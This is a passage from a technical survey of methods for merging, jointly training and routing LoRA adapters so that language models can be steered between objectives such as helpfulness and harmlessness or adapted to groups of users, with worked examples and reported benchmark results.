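The user wants the θ that maximizes λR₁ + (1 − λ)R₂. At the maximum the derivative is zero:

−2ηλ(θ − θ₁) − 2η(1 − λ)(θ − θ₂) = 0.

Dividing by −2η and rearranging gives θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂. The best compromise is exactly the average of θ₁ and θ₂, weighted by the user's preference weights.

The rate η is called the curvature. If the two rewards have different curvatures, η₁ and η₂, but each curvature is the same in every direction, the best point still lies on the line between the specialists. The share of θ₁ becomes λη₁/(λη₁ + (1 − λ)η₂). With λ at 0.5 and η₂ four times η₁, the first specialist should get 20% of the weight instead of 50%. A developer can find such a share by trying several values on held-out prompts.

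Curvature that varies by direction is harder to handle. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with just two parameters, x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and their equal-weight average is (2, 0). Both rewards have the same curvature in the x direction, so the best x value is halfway between the specialists, at 2. In the y direction, the second reward has four times the curvature of the first, so the best y value is (1 × 1 + 4 × (−1))/5 = −0.6. The best equal-weight compromise is therefore (2, −0.6), which isn't on the line between the specialists.

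The combined reward is −2.6 at the best point overall and −3.5 at the plain average. The best point on the line, about (2.43, −0.43), scores −2.86. Tuning the proportions therefore recovers about 70% of the reward lost by plain averaging. It can't recover the rest because x and y need different proportions.

Rame and colleagues also put a limit on the damage under this quadratic assumption. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction, and suppose each specialist scores Δ below the other on the other's reward. For an equal balance, their bound simplifies to

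shortfall ≤ (Δ/4) · ((M − 1)/(M + 1))².

The best merge falls short by at most 2.8% of Δ when M is 2, and 17% when M is 10. This limit is reliable only while the specialists stay close enough for the quadratic assumption to hold. Estimating curvature in a model with billions of parameters is also hard, so a developer usually has to test a merge directly.

### Average the products, not the factors

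LoRA makes it easy to get the averaging wrong. An adapter's matrices B and A affect the model only through their product. An equal merge of two adapters should give

½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂.

A developer might instead average the two B matrices and the two A matrices, and then multiply the results:

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼B₁A₁ + ¼B₂A₂ + ¼B₁A₂ + ¼B₂A₁.

Each specialist's own change now has half the strength it should have. The new cross terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, apply one adapter's changes based on the input features that the other detects, a combination that neither training run tested.

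Suppose one adapter adds 1 to only the top-left entry of a 2 by 2 matrix, and a second adds 1 to only the bottom-right entry. Averaging the products gives ½ in those two entries and 0 elsewhere, whereas averaging the factors gives ¼ in all four.

Reversing the sign of both B and A leaves their product unchanged, so two adapters can have the same effect but opposite factors. Averaging those factors gives zero, and the merged adapter does nothing. Averaging the factors gives the same result as averaging the products if both adapters share the same A. A developer can ensure this by freezing A at a common starting value and training only B.

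Averaging the products of two rank-16 adapters can produce a change of rank 32. The developer can store the larger adapter, fold the change into the base weights, or compress it back to rank 16 with some loss. The server can also keep the specialists separate and add their outputs in each user's proportions, which lets users with different balances share a batch. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) sums the products in this way.

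*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) averages the adapters' factors to keep the rank fixed. It evolves a population of adapters, scores them on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and keeps those that score well. A bad merge does little harm because selection can remove it, but a developer who merges adapters at a user's request has no such selection step.

### Changing what the specialists learn

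Xie and colleagues deal with uneven curvature by training each specialist on a mixture of all the rewards, with most of the weight on one of them. In their two-parameter example, specialists trained on 40/60 and 60/40 mixtures end up at about (2.2, −0.71) and (1.8, −0.45). Their average is (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best compromise. These specialists are already closer to the compromises people want, so averaging moves the parameters a shorter distance.

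The merging proportions have to change too. If the mixtures are 70/30 and 30/70, a user who wants a 70/30 balance should get the first specialist alone. For a user who cares only about the first objective, the formula gives the specialists weights of 1.75 and −0.75, so the merge extrapolates beyond what the developer trained.

Xie and colleagues compared the methods by hypervolume, the area of score combinations that a method's settings match or beat, measured from a fixed reference point. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Bone Soups reached 1.24 for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 1.06 for rewarded soups. For two measures of summary quality, Bone Soups reached 1.12 and rewarded soups 0.61, though a method that writes the desired scores into the prompt reached 1.23. On long answers to questions, with a smaller model, the gains were smaller, for example 0.86 compared with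 0.82 for completeness and relevance. Bone Soups also moves the merged model further from its starting point by a tuned amount, which may account for some of the improvement. Reward models and GPT-4 judged all the outputs.

Bone Soups still needs only one full run for each objective, plus short trials to choose the mixture. But it loses some of the independence that makes merging attractive. Adding an objective changes every specialist's mixture, so the developer would have to retrain them all. If each objective represented one group's preferences, each group's specialist would also learn partly from the other groups' judgements.

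Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, keep the helpfulness and harmlessness objectives separate and train two models for each. One learns from the preference pairs with DPO, and the other from the same pairs with the labels swapped, so that it favours the worse answers. Subtracting the second model's weights from the first's gives a "preference vector" for that objective. The developer adds both vectors to the starting model, scaling each one as the user wishes.

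On Llama-3.1-8B, using the full vectors instead of only the positive updates, which come from training on the correct labels, raised the helpfulness score from 1.45 to 2.00 and the harmlessness score from 1.27 to 3.25. Some of this gain may come from taking a bigger step. If the two updates have similar lengths, the angle Liang and colleagues report between them makes the full vector about 1.8 times as long as the positive update. A fairer test would scale the positive update by the same factor.

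Human judges compared Preference Vector's answers with those of three other methods. On helpfulness, Preference Vector beat 77.5% of rival answers and rewarded soups beat 38.4%. Rewarded soups did slightly better on harmlessness, at 58.6% compared with 52.2%. Preference Vector refused 10.1% of harmless questions, while rewarded soups refused 18.9%. Preference Vector trained in four hours on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 31 hours for rewarded soups. It was faster because it uses DPO instead of PPO, even though it needs twice as many specialists.

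Adding more vectors caused them to interfere with each other. On a 3-billion-parameter model, Liang and colleagues added vectors for honesty and for emotionally supportive counselling. With all four vectors, every score was better than the starting model's, but helpfulness fell from 1.39 to 1.01 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67. Adding the counselling vector without the honesty vector pushed honesty below its starting level.

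### Handling conflicts during the merge

TIES and DARE edit the updates after training, before combining them. TIES first removes the small changes from each specialist. Where the remaining changes to a weight have opposite signs, it keeps the sign with the larger total and averages only the changes that agree. If one specialist raises a weight by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.1, TIES raises it by 0.3, whereas plain averaging raises it by 0.1. DARE drops most of the changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate, multiplying them by ten if it drops 90%. Guo and colleagues cite DARE's finding that 90–99% of the changes from fine-tuning are redundant, so dropping most of them makes conflicts between specialists rarer with little loss in performance.

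TIES and DARE were designed for combining skills, where a conflict between updates is usually an accident, but a conflict between preference groups can be a real disagreement. TIES settles it in favour of the group with the larger update. Both methods also edit individual entries of the full update, so the result is generally no longer low-rank and takes up more space than a LoRA adapter. Karouzos and Aletras included both among their merging baselines, and joint training achieved a higher hypervolume than any of these baselines on the two tasks where they tested all four of their models. A router can instead choose between unmerged adapters, as in hierarchical experts (HoE).

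*MapReduce LoRA* trains one adapter for each preference in parallel, merges them into the shared base model, and repeats the process from the improved base. Short rounds should keep the adapters close together, which is when averaging works best. But each merge builds one balance of preferences into the base, so the method adds learned tokens for each reward, which users can combine to adjust the balance later.

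The published results are for image and video models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, scores improved by 36.1% for following the prompt, 4.6% for predicted human preference and 55.7% for legible text in the image. On the video model HunyuanVideo, visual quality improved by 48.1% and motion quality by 90.0%. These gains show that several rewards can rise together when they are compatible, as attractiveness and legibility can be in a picture, but two groups may want incompatible answers to the same question.

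### Combining inputs instead of weights

Learned tokens can also replace adapters entirely. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents each safety rule by a few learned vectors, which the frozen base model reads as if they were words at the start of the prompt. To apply several rules, the developer places their tokens one after another, so there are no weights to average and no cross terms. Users with different rules can also share a batch without special software.

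The rules cover addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, topics a service might restrict for children but allow for adults. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five tokens for a rule have about 20,500 parameters, compared with 33.6 million for the LoRA adapter in the same tests. With four rules active, the model using the tokens refused 100% of the requests it should refuse and 1.8% of those it should answer. With the LoRA adapter, the rates were 98.9% and 6.1%. With written instructions, the model refused only 44.5% of the requests it should refuse.

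Separately trained tokens can still interfere, with one rule's tokens dominating another's. Peng and colleagues therefore train the tokens in many combinations from the start. A developer can still add a rule later by training its tokens while holding the old ones fixed. Refusing is also unusually simple to learn, because every forbidden request has the same target answer, so five tokens may not be enough for a group's broader views.

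## Can adapters be trained together for every balance of preferences?

Merging relies on averaging to produce the balances between specialists. A developer can instead train on those balances directly, repeating three steps:

1. Draw preference weights λ, say 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness.
2. Configure the model with that λ and generate answers to some prompts.
3. Score the answers on every objective, add up the scores using the same λ, and update the trainable parameters.

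After many rounds with different λ, one set of parameters covers the whole range, and each user can choose a λ without further training.

In the two-parameter example from Bone Soups, the specialists were at (1, 1) and (3, −1). Their equal-weight average scored −3.5, while the best possible compromise scored −2.6. Suppose the developer still uses a straight line, θ = λa + (1 − λ)b, but picks the endpoints a and b that give the best average result over all λ from 0 to 1. These are about (1, 0.27) and (3, −1.18). Their midpoint, (2, −0.45), scores −2.65, which closes 94% of the gap between plain averaging and the best compromise. But a user who cares only about the first reward now gets a score of −0.53, when a specialist would give 0. Joint training improves results for mixed preferences by making them worse for users who care about only one reward, which is a form of interference.

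### Where the preference weights enter the model

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put λ inside a single low-rank adapter. They write the change to each weight matrix as a sum of simple directions, each with its own strength, called a singular value:

W = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ + s(λ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + … + λₘpₘqₘᵀ).

The k directions with strengths σ are the same for every user. Each objective also has its own direction, pᵢqᵢᵀ, whose strength is its preference weight times a learned scale s. Without the scale, a preference weight of 0.5 would swamp the learned strengths, which were usually between 0.01 and 0.00001. Zhong and colleagues tried fixed scales from 1 down to 0.00001, and all of them did much worse than learning a separate scale for each matrix.

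With k set to 8, an adapter for ten objectives needs a rank of only 18. When a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was trained for helpfulness and harmlessness with reinforcement learning, Panacea reached a hypervolume of 915, compared with 517 for rewarded soups. With DPO, the gap nearly disappeared, with Panacea at 0.322 and rewarded soups at 0.319. The DPO figures are on a different scale because they measure how accurately the model ranks preference pairs. The largest test used models trained on example answers and covered ten qualities, including humour, formality and sycophancy. Panacea reached 0.12 and merging 0.01, perhaps partly because an equal merge of ten specialists applies each one's change at a tenth of its strength.

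Panacea even beat 11 models trained separately for balances in steps of 0.1, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the objectives helping one another. But a separately trained model has only one balance to learn and should do at least as well with enough training, so the 11 models had probably not been trained enough. Zhong and colleagues also prove that Panacea recovers every optimal trade-off, but the proof assumes that the adapter can reach the optimum for every λ. The adapter has only one direction per objective in each matrix, so this assumption may well fail.

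*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang et al., 2024) offers a more general framework that combines multi-task training with parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The model can receive λ through the prompt or through its parameters. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the parameter version as putting the reward weights into the attention layers. Wang and colleagues report better trade-offs than existing methods on two summarization datasets.

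Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2024), in *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters*, give each objective a whole adapter and mix the adapters by λ:

W(λ) = W₀ + (α/r)(λ₁B₁A₁ + … + λₘBₘAₘ).

This is the same formula as a merge of LoRA specialists, but here the adapters are trained while mixed together, and the same λ weights both the adapters and the losses. Each new objective adds a full adapter, so storage grows much faster than in Panacea.

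Dimitriadis and colleagues also replaced random sampling of λ with a fixed schedule. If several random draws in a row favour one objective, the shared parameters drift away from the other, and a sudden jump between extremes makes training unstable. Their schedule starts near equal weights and moves towards the extremes, so the model first learns what suits every objective. They tested the method on image tasks such as scene understanding, not on preferences or language models. On those tasks, it needed 4.2% to 6.3% more memory than a single network.

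### Steering a frozen model with a small reward model

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, leave the main model unchanged even when it generates answers. They train one small reward model, conditioned on λ, to score each possible next token. The system then combines the two models' probabilities:

P(next token) ∝ P_base(token) · P_reward,λ(token)^(1/β).

Suppose the base model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With β at 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so after normalisation the second token's probability rises from 0.4 to about 0.73. A different λ changes the reward model's probabilities and could favour the first token.

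The reward model's adapter is BM(λ)A, where M is a small square matrix between LoRA's two thin matrices, B and A. Half of the adapter is the same for everyone, and a linear layer turns λ into the part of M that controls the other half. Panacea can only strengthen or weaken one direction for each objective, whereas M can recombine the columns of B with the rows of A. In a test with adapters of roughly equal size, this design reached a hypervolume of 113.4 and Panacea's reached 101.8. Reward models trained separately for each objective reached 99.3.

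A developer can train a small reward model to steer a model that is too large to train. Lin and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a 65-billion-parameter model. They also used a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model to guide a 7-billion-parameter model on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. In this three-objective test, one conditioned reward model reached a hypervolume of 82.1, compared with 44.4 for three separate reward models.

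PARM's drawback is that two models have to run for every token. Replacing three reward models with one only cut the time for 512 tokens from 48 to 39 seconds. An adapter on the main model avoids the second model, so PARM makes most sense when training the main model is impossible or too expensive.

### How LambdaMix trains its adapters

LambdaMix, by Karouzos and Aletras, applies the mixed adapters of Dimitriadis and colleagues to language models. Each objective has a rank-8 adapter on the attention layers, and the adapters are trained with GRPO. For each update, LambdaMix picks a λ, uses it to mix the adapters, and generates eight answers to each of eight prompts.

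Reward models or automatic checks then score every answer on both objectives. LambdaMix normalizes each reward separately, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over the eight answers to the prompt. Otherwise, a reward that varies by several points between answers would dominate one that varies by a tenth of a point, whatever λ was. LambdaMix then weights the normalized rewards by λ, adds them, and standardizes the sums across the batch. GRPO uses these totals to update the adapters, under the usual KL penalty.

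The λ schedule has four anchors: helpfulness only, harmlessness only, equal weights, and one random balance. All four start at equal weights and spread out during training. By update 30 of 500, the two extreme anchors each put about 98% of the weight on one preference. After that, roughly half the updates train one adapter almost alone, much like specialist training. A quarter train the equal balance, and the rest train the random balance, which gradually moves towards one side. Karouzos and Aletras test 11 balances, so most of those in between still rely on interpolation, though between adapters that have been trained together.

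### What LambdaMix achieved

Karouzos and Aletras tested four base models on answering risky questions helpfully but harmlessly, and on solving maths problems while obeying instructions about format or length. They also tested the two largest models on rewriting online comments to keep the wording but hide clues about the writer, such as age or occupation. The table gives the hypervolume for each test. Task arithmetic, one of the competing methods, is a form of merging that sets each specialist's strength independently.

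| Task | Base model | LambdaMix | LambdaMix without separate normalization | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | Olmo 3 7B | 0.763 | 0.703 | 0.784 (HoE) |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.765 (task arithmetic) |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8735 | 0.848 | 0.7760 (prompt conditioning) |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.855 | 0.827 | 0.796 (prompt conditioning) |
| Maths and instructions | Olmo 3 7B | 0.529 | 0.514 | 0.558 (HoE) |
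| | Qwen3-4B | 0.656 | 0.737 | 0.599 (DARE merging) |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.810 | 0.759 | 0.695 (specialists) |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.890 | 0.898 | 0.830 (specialists) |
| Rewriting comments | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.386 | 0.438 | 0.429 (HoE) |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.446 | 0.455 | 0.441 (specialists) |

Karouzos and Aletras rescale the scores so that −9 becomes 0 and 9 becomes 1. At the equal balance on Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix scored 5.586 for helpfulness and 8.487 for harmlessness, which covers a rectangle of 0.810 × 0.972 = 0.787. Prompt conditioning, which trains one adapter and writes λ into the prompt, covered 0.762 at the same balance. The other ten settings added about 0.086 for LambdaMix but only 0.014 for prompt conditioning, so most of LambdaMix's lead comes from giving users a wider range of choices.

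Across all 11 settings, LambdaMix's average helpfulness varied by 1.93 points and its average harmlessness by 1.98, compared with 0.30 and 0.38 for prompt conditioning. Raising an objective's weight almost always raised its average score, but scores for single answers were less predictable. For a question about manipulation in marketing, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 with full weight on harmlessness to 5.8 with equal weights, then rose to 7.8 with full weight on helpfulness.

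Separate normalization helped all four models on helpfulness and harmlessness, but only two on maths, and it hurt both on rewriting. The maths and rewriting scores already lie between 0 and 1, so they need a common scale less, and dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate rare outcomes. For example, a wrong answer to a maths problem scores 0.9 standard deviations below average when four of eight answers are wrong, but 2.5 below when it is the only wrong one. On Qwen3.5-9B, the normalized version did worse at rewriting than plain merging, which reached 0.419. A developer should probably test both versions for each new pair of objectives.

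HoE, which routes between adapters, outperformed LambdaMix on both tasks with Olmo 3 7B. Some of the other methods compared with LambdaMix may have scored lower than they could have, because all the methods shared an optimization set-up and a learning rate that suits one design can be poor for another. Karouzos and Aletras's implementation of Panacea reached 0.691 on Qwen3.5-9B, barely above the untrained model's 0.685 and below simple merging at 0.743, whereas Zhong and colleagues had found Panacea far better than merging. PRISM, a training method unrelated to the dataset of that name, combines predictions from a separate branch for each reward and reached only 0.696.

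### Why λ has to control both parts

λ does two jobs in LambdaMix: it mixes the adapters that write the answers, and it weights the rewards for those answers. Karouzos and Aletras tested each job separately on Qwen3.5-9B. They fixed one or both at equal weights during training, then tried the usual 11 mixtures.

| What λ controlled in training | Hypervolume | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness |
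|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter mixture and reward weights | 0.8735 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Adapter mixture only | 0.8144 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.7960 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.8203 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The adapters learn to specialize only when λ changes both the mixture and the reward weights during training. If λ changes only the mixture, every mixture is rewarded for the same balance, so training doesn't make the adapters differ and changing λ later has almost no effect. If λ changes only the reward weights, the same mixture is rewarded for helpfulness in one update and harmlessness in the next. The model gets no information about the current weights, so it learns roughly the average balance, and the changing rewards add noise to training.

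In the last row of the table, both jobs are fixed, so the model is trained only for equal weights. It still scored 0.8203, well above the best rival's 0.7760. Nearly half of LambdaMix's lead must therefore come from something other than varying λ, such as the extra capacity of two adapters or how they were initialized.

The fixed model also did better at its one balance. Its scores barely changed across the 11 mixtures, so each setting must cover at least 0.80 by itself, compared with LambdaMix's 0.787 at equal weights. The fixed model trained on that balance for all 500 updates, whereas LambdaMix did so for only about a quarter of its updates. For a developer who needs only one balance, training for it directly is the better choice.

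### What one run saves

Karouzos and Aletras count the training runs, generated answers and stored parameters for each approach on Qwen3.5-9B:

| Approach | Training runs | Answers generated in training | Adapter parameters | Balances available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | any |
| Prompt conditioning | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | any |
| Merging two specialists | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | any |
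| HoE | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | any |
| Five specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

LambdaMix needs a fifth as much training as the five specialists and stores two-fifths as many parameters. It also beat all five on both scores at equal weights. It saves less compared with merging, since both store two adapters and LambdaMix only halves the number of answers. Adding an objective later still takes fewer resources with merging. These counts don't include elapsed time.

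### Is it enough to put λ in the prompt?

Prompt conditioning needs the fewest resources of the options in the table, but without training it tends to steer the model weakly. *MATO* (2026) found that preference prompts alone produced good answers but spread them unevenly over the possible trade-offs, perhaps because a model struggles to judge the relative importance of preferences from one combined instruction.

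*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) introduces MAESTRO, a method that trains the model with PPO on many balances of preferences, λ. Each prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. During training, MAESTRO regularly estimates which balances currently earn the lowest weighted scores and samples those more often.

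This adjustment is useful because no fixed sampling method worked for every pair of objectives. Sampling mostly near equal weights was the best fixed choice for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the model with hardly any range. If a balance scores badly because its objectives conflict, though, extra training there won't help much.

On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, MAESTRO had a higher hypervolume than Panacea and rewarded soups on all three pairs of objectives, averaged over five runs. It took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.53 for rewarded soups, 20.37 for Panacea and 101.94 for 11 separately trained models, or about 9.3 each. MAESTRO therefore learned the whole range of balances in no more GPU time than a separate model needed to learn one. Panacea took longer partly because it made extra passes through the data.

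Lee and colleagues didn't test LambdaMix, so it's unclear which method is better. Karouzos and Aletras's prompts gave only a label and a number for each objective, and Lee and colleagues found that leaving out the descriptions reduced the range at the extremes. The prompt-conditioning baseline could probably have been stronger, so I would not treat LambdaMix's wide lead over it as evidence that λ must enter through the weights.

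### From balances of objectives to groups of people

All these results depend on automatic scores. Karouzos and Aletras trained and tested with the same kind of scorer, so some of the gains may come from learning which features the scorer rewards. This is less of a worry for the maths task, where a program checks the answer, than for helpfulness. *MATO* warns that trained methods are especially prone to exploiting flaws in reward models. When Lee and colleagues rescored existing answers with reward models that no method had trained on, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the performance of a rival method that had learned to hit target reward values collapsed. LambdaMix has not been tested this way. Karouzos and Aletras also report no repeat runs, and the rewriting task has only 111 test comments, so its small differences could easily be due to chance.

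LambdaMix has only been tried with two objectives at a time, and its "groups" are preference weights chosen by the experimenters. No group of people supplied judgements or rated the answers.

Extending it to people is not straightforward. Suppose each of two communities has its own reward model and its own adapter. A member of the first community wants λ = (1, 0), which switches the other adapter off. Training only on such extremes would produce two separate adapters that learn nothing from each other. Training on mixtures would let the adapters share what they learn, but few members of either community want an answer halfway between the two. Panacea's common directions are more useful here, because every user's judgements can train them even when λ is at an extreme.

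## Can a router choose the right adapters?

LambdaMix applies the same adapter proportions to every word of an answer, because those proportions come directly from λ. In a mixture of LoRA experts, the router can change the proportions from one word to the next. Groups could then share experts except where they disagree.

### How a router combines experts

At each adapted layer, the mixture works in four steps:

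1. The layer receives x, a list of numbers that represents the current token.
2. The router multiplies x by a small trained matrix, which gives one score for each expert.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights g that sum to one.
4. Each expert computes its own LoRA correction, and the layer adds the weighted corrections to the frozen output:

output = W₀x + g₁B₁A₁x + … + g_N B_N A_N x.

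Suppose three experts get scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, giving weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For one number in the layer's output, the frozen layer gives 1.0 and the experts' corrections are 0.4, −0.2 and 1.0. The result is 1.0 + 0.67 × 0.4 − 0.24 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 1.0 ≈ 1.31.

Many systems use only the highest-scoring experts. With the top two, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the result is 1.24. If the router also received the user's identity as input, it might score the experts 0, 1 and 2 for the same token from another user. The third expert would then get the 0.73 weight, and the result would be 1.68.

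If the router gave every input the same weights, the experts would add up to one fixed matrix, and eight rank-8 experts could do nothing that a single rank-64 adapter couldn't. The mixture is useful only if the weights change between inputs or users that need different treatment, which depends on what the router can read. A router that reads only the prompt gives the same weights to two people who send the same prompt, even if their preferences differ.

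### When a few experts get all the traffic

During training, the size of an expert's update depends on its weight. An expert with a weight of 0.9 gets a signal 18 times as strong as it would with a weight of 0.05. An expert that starts slightly ahead therefore improves faster and is given more weight. If the system uses only the top two experts, the others don't learn from that input. This can lead to router collapse, where the router sends every input to the same few experts and leaves the rest unused.

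The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss:

L = N(f₁P₁ + … + f_N P_N),

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives it. With three experts and one choice per token, perfectly even traffic gives a loss of 1. If every token goes to the first expert, with an average weight of 0.9, the loss is 2.7.

Splitting traffic evenly among experts is a questionable goal for preference groups, which are rarely the same size. Suppose 80% of users belong to one community and 20% to another. If each of three experts must take a third of the traffic, the minority can't fill even one of them. At least 40% of the traffic to any expert the minority uses must then come from the majority, so interference between the groups returns.

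### PMoL: experts tied to objectives

In *PMoL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) replaced even balancing with a loss that ties experts to preferences. Their three groups are the objectives of helpfulness, harmlessness and empathy. They used 10,000 preference pairs for each, taking the first two sets from HH-RLHF. For empathy, they took the preferred answers from emotional-support conversations and generated the rejected ones with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

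The router's only input is the token's representation. Each objective has its own set of experts, and an extra loss trains the router to favor that set when a training pair comes from that objective. If each objective has two experts, a harmlessness pair has a target weight of 0.4 for each harmlessness expert and zero for the other four. The loss is the KL divergence between the target and actual weights. Liu and colleagues multiply it by 0.1 and add it to the DPO loss.

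They also include an "empty expert" that adds nothing, so the router can rely more on the frozen model. It raised the average score only slightly, from 1.698 to 1.714.

A separate reward model for each objective scored the results:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMoL on all three objectives | 1.447 | 0.962 | 2.735 |
| PMoL without the extra loss | 1.481 | 0.638 | 2.843 |
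| One LoRA adapter on all three | 1.474 | 0.615 | 2.762 |
| Full training on all three | 0.875 | 0.982 | 1.572 |
| A separate LoRA adapter for each | 1.597 | 1.238 | 2.857 |

PMoL was much more harmless than the single adapter and lost very little on the other two objectives. But the experts and router did almost nothing for harmlessness by themselves, since PMoL scored close to the single adapter without the extra loss. Ordinary balancing losses lowered the average score, from 1.654 with no extra loss to 1.634 with a loss that pushes all experts towards equal weights and 1.553 with a standard load-balancing loss.

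In the published formula, PMoL's loss is lowest when the objective's own experts take all the weight, even though the target weights add up to 0.8, which should leave some for other experts. Under this formula, raising the total to 1 should only make the loss a quarter stronger. Liu and colleagues report that this change cut the average score from 1.714 to 1.486, so their code may differ from the formula.

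The separate adapters beat PMoL on all three objectives, but with PMoL nobody has to specify which objective applies. The router can infer it from the message, for example that empathy matters when the message is about grief. This suits a single model with several objectives, but it doesn't help when two communities want different answers to the same message, because PMoL receives no information about the user.

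### HoE: routing by a chosen balance

HoE gives users that choice through preference weights λ, so its groups are balances of objectives. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, build most of the system from existing models:

1. They take a fully trained specialist for each objective and subtract the base model's weights. Singular value decomposition writes the difference as a sum of simple directions, ordered by strength. Keeping the strongest ones gives a LoRA adapter that approximates the specialist.
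2. They merge the specialists' differences for a balance in between, such as equal weights, and compress the result into another adapter.
3. They freeze all the adapters and train small routers with reinforcement learning, each for one particular balance.
4. When a user chooses λ, HoE finds the nearest stored adapters and routers and combines them in proportions that reproduce λ.

Suppose HoE has adapters for helpfulness weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a router trained for 0.75. If a user asks for 0.7, the two nearest points are 0.75 and 0.5. Since 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, the router contributes 80% and the 0.5 adapter contributes 20%.

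A router has far fewer parameters than an adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and two adapters, the router has 8,194, while a single rank-128 adapter has over a million. Training a router on a weighted sum of rewards often pushed the model towards one extreme. Li and colleagues therefore train the router to improve whichever objective is currently doing worst after preference weighting.

Li and colleagues compared HoE with 15 other methods, using 14 objectives and 200 balances. HoE had a better trade-off curve than rewarded soups in every two-objective test. It also beat Rewards-in-Context, which writes the desired balance into the prompt, in five of seven tests. Rewards-in-Context did slightly better at some balances of helpfulness and harmlessness. They think this is because its online training handles strong conflicts better. On five equally weighted measures of answer quality, HoE averaged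 62.1, Rewards-in-Context 61.1 and rewarded soups 58.2. Most of these scores come from reward models.

Routing accounts for only part of HoE's success. Adding one router to the two specialists' adapters brought modest gains, while adding one merged adapter instead brought large gains near its own balance of preferences. Adding both covered nearly the whole range of balances.

Li and colleagues describe HoE as needing almost no training, but this assumes someone has already trained a specialist for each objective. The adapters are also large. Li and colleagues found rank 128 sufficient for the assistant objectives, and maths performance dropped noticeably at lower ranks. A rank-128 adapter on all the large matrices of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 670 MB, eight times as much as a rank-16 one.

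*V-RoLoRA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces HoE's sliding scale with a list of values that are each either on or off. The router takes this list as input and chooses one set of expert weights for the whole answer. Training starts with example answers and continues with GRPO, which rewards an answer if a small classifier detects the requested values in it.

On a test of ten human values with Qwen3-8B, V-RoLoRA scored 0.548 on micro-F1, which common values dominate, and the best competing adapter scored 0.508. But V-RoLoRA trailed the best competitor on macro-F1, which counts rare and common values equally, in all four combinations of test and base model. With Llama on the same test, it scored 0.334 and the best competitor 0.454. Wang and colleagues suspect that the classifier rewards common combinations too readily. The gain in micro-F1 seems to come from GRPO, because without it V-RoLoRA's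 published scores are identical to those of MOELoRA, an older mixture.

### PROPER: from everyone, to groups, to one user

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PROPER*, route by the identity of the user. Here the groups are sets of people, which the router forms during training without labels. The method has three stages, and each one learns what the previous stages missed:

1. One LoRA adapter learns the task from everybody's data, and its changes become part of the base weights.
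2. Several experts learn group differences. The router reads both the text and a list of numbers representing the user, which it learns along the way.
3. Each user gets a small adapter of their own, and a second router uses that adapter's output to decide which group experts to add.

Zhang and colleagues reject load balancing because they want users to rely on different experts. Their loss adds up the overlap between every pair of users' expert weights, which is 1 if both users rely entirely on the same expert and 0 if they rely entirely on different ones. This total is lowest when each user has a single expert and the users are split equally among the experts, so the loss still favours groups of equal size. The router can learn which users belong together only from the training examples, not from this loss.

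PROPER's router can't separate users completely. It applies softmax to the text scores and to the user scores, which puts both between 0 and 1, then adds them and applies softmax again. The summed scores of two experts can therefore differ by at most 2, so no expert can have more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. This guarantees some sharing between groups, which may help users with little data.

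Zhang and colleagues tested PROPER on six tasks from LaMP, a personalization benchmark: choosing which paper an author would cite, tagging films, predicting product ratings, writing news headlines, writing titles for academic papers, and rewriting tweets in a user's style. None of the tasks uses preference pairs. They used Llama-2-7B as the base model and had 100 test users.

Film tagging improved most. Accuracy was 59.3% after the first stage, 70.1% after the group stage and 74.7% with personal adapters. OPPU, which gives each user an adapter but has no group stage, reached 61.3% at best. A mixture whose router used only the text reached 65.9%, so about 6.6 points of the group stage's gain didn't require information about the user, which added the other 4.2.

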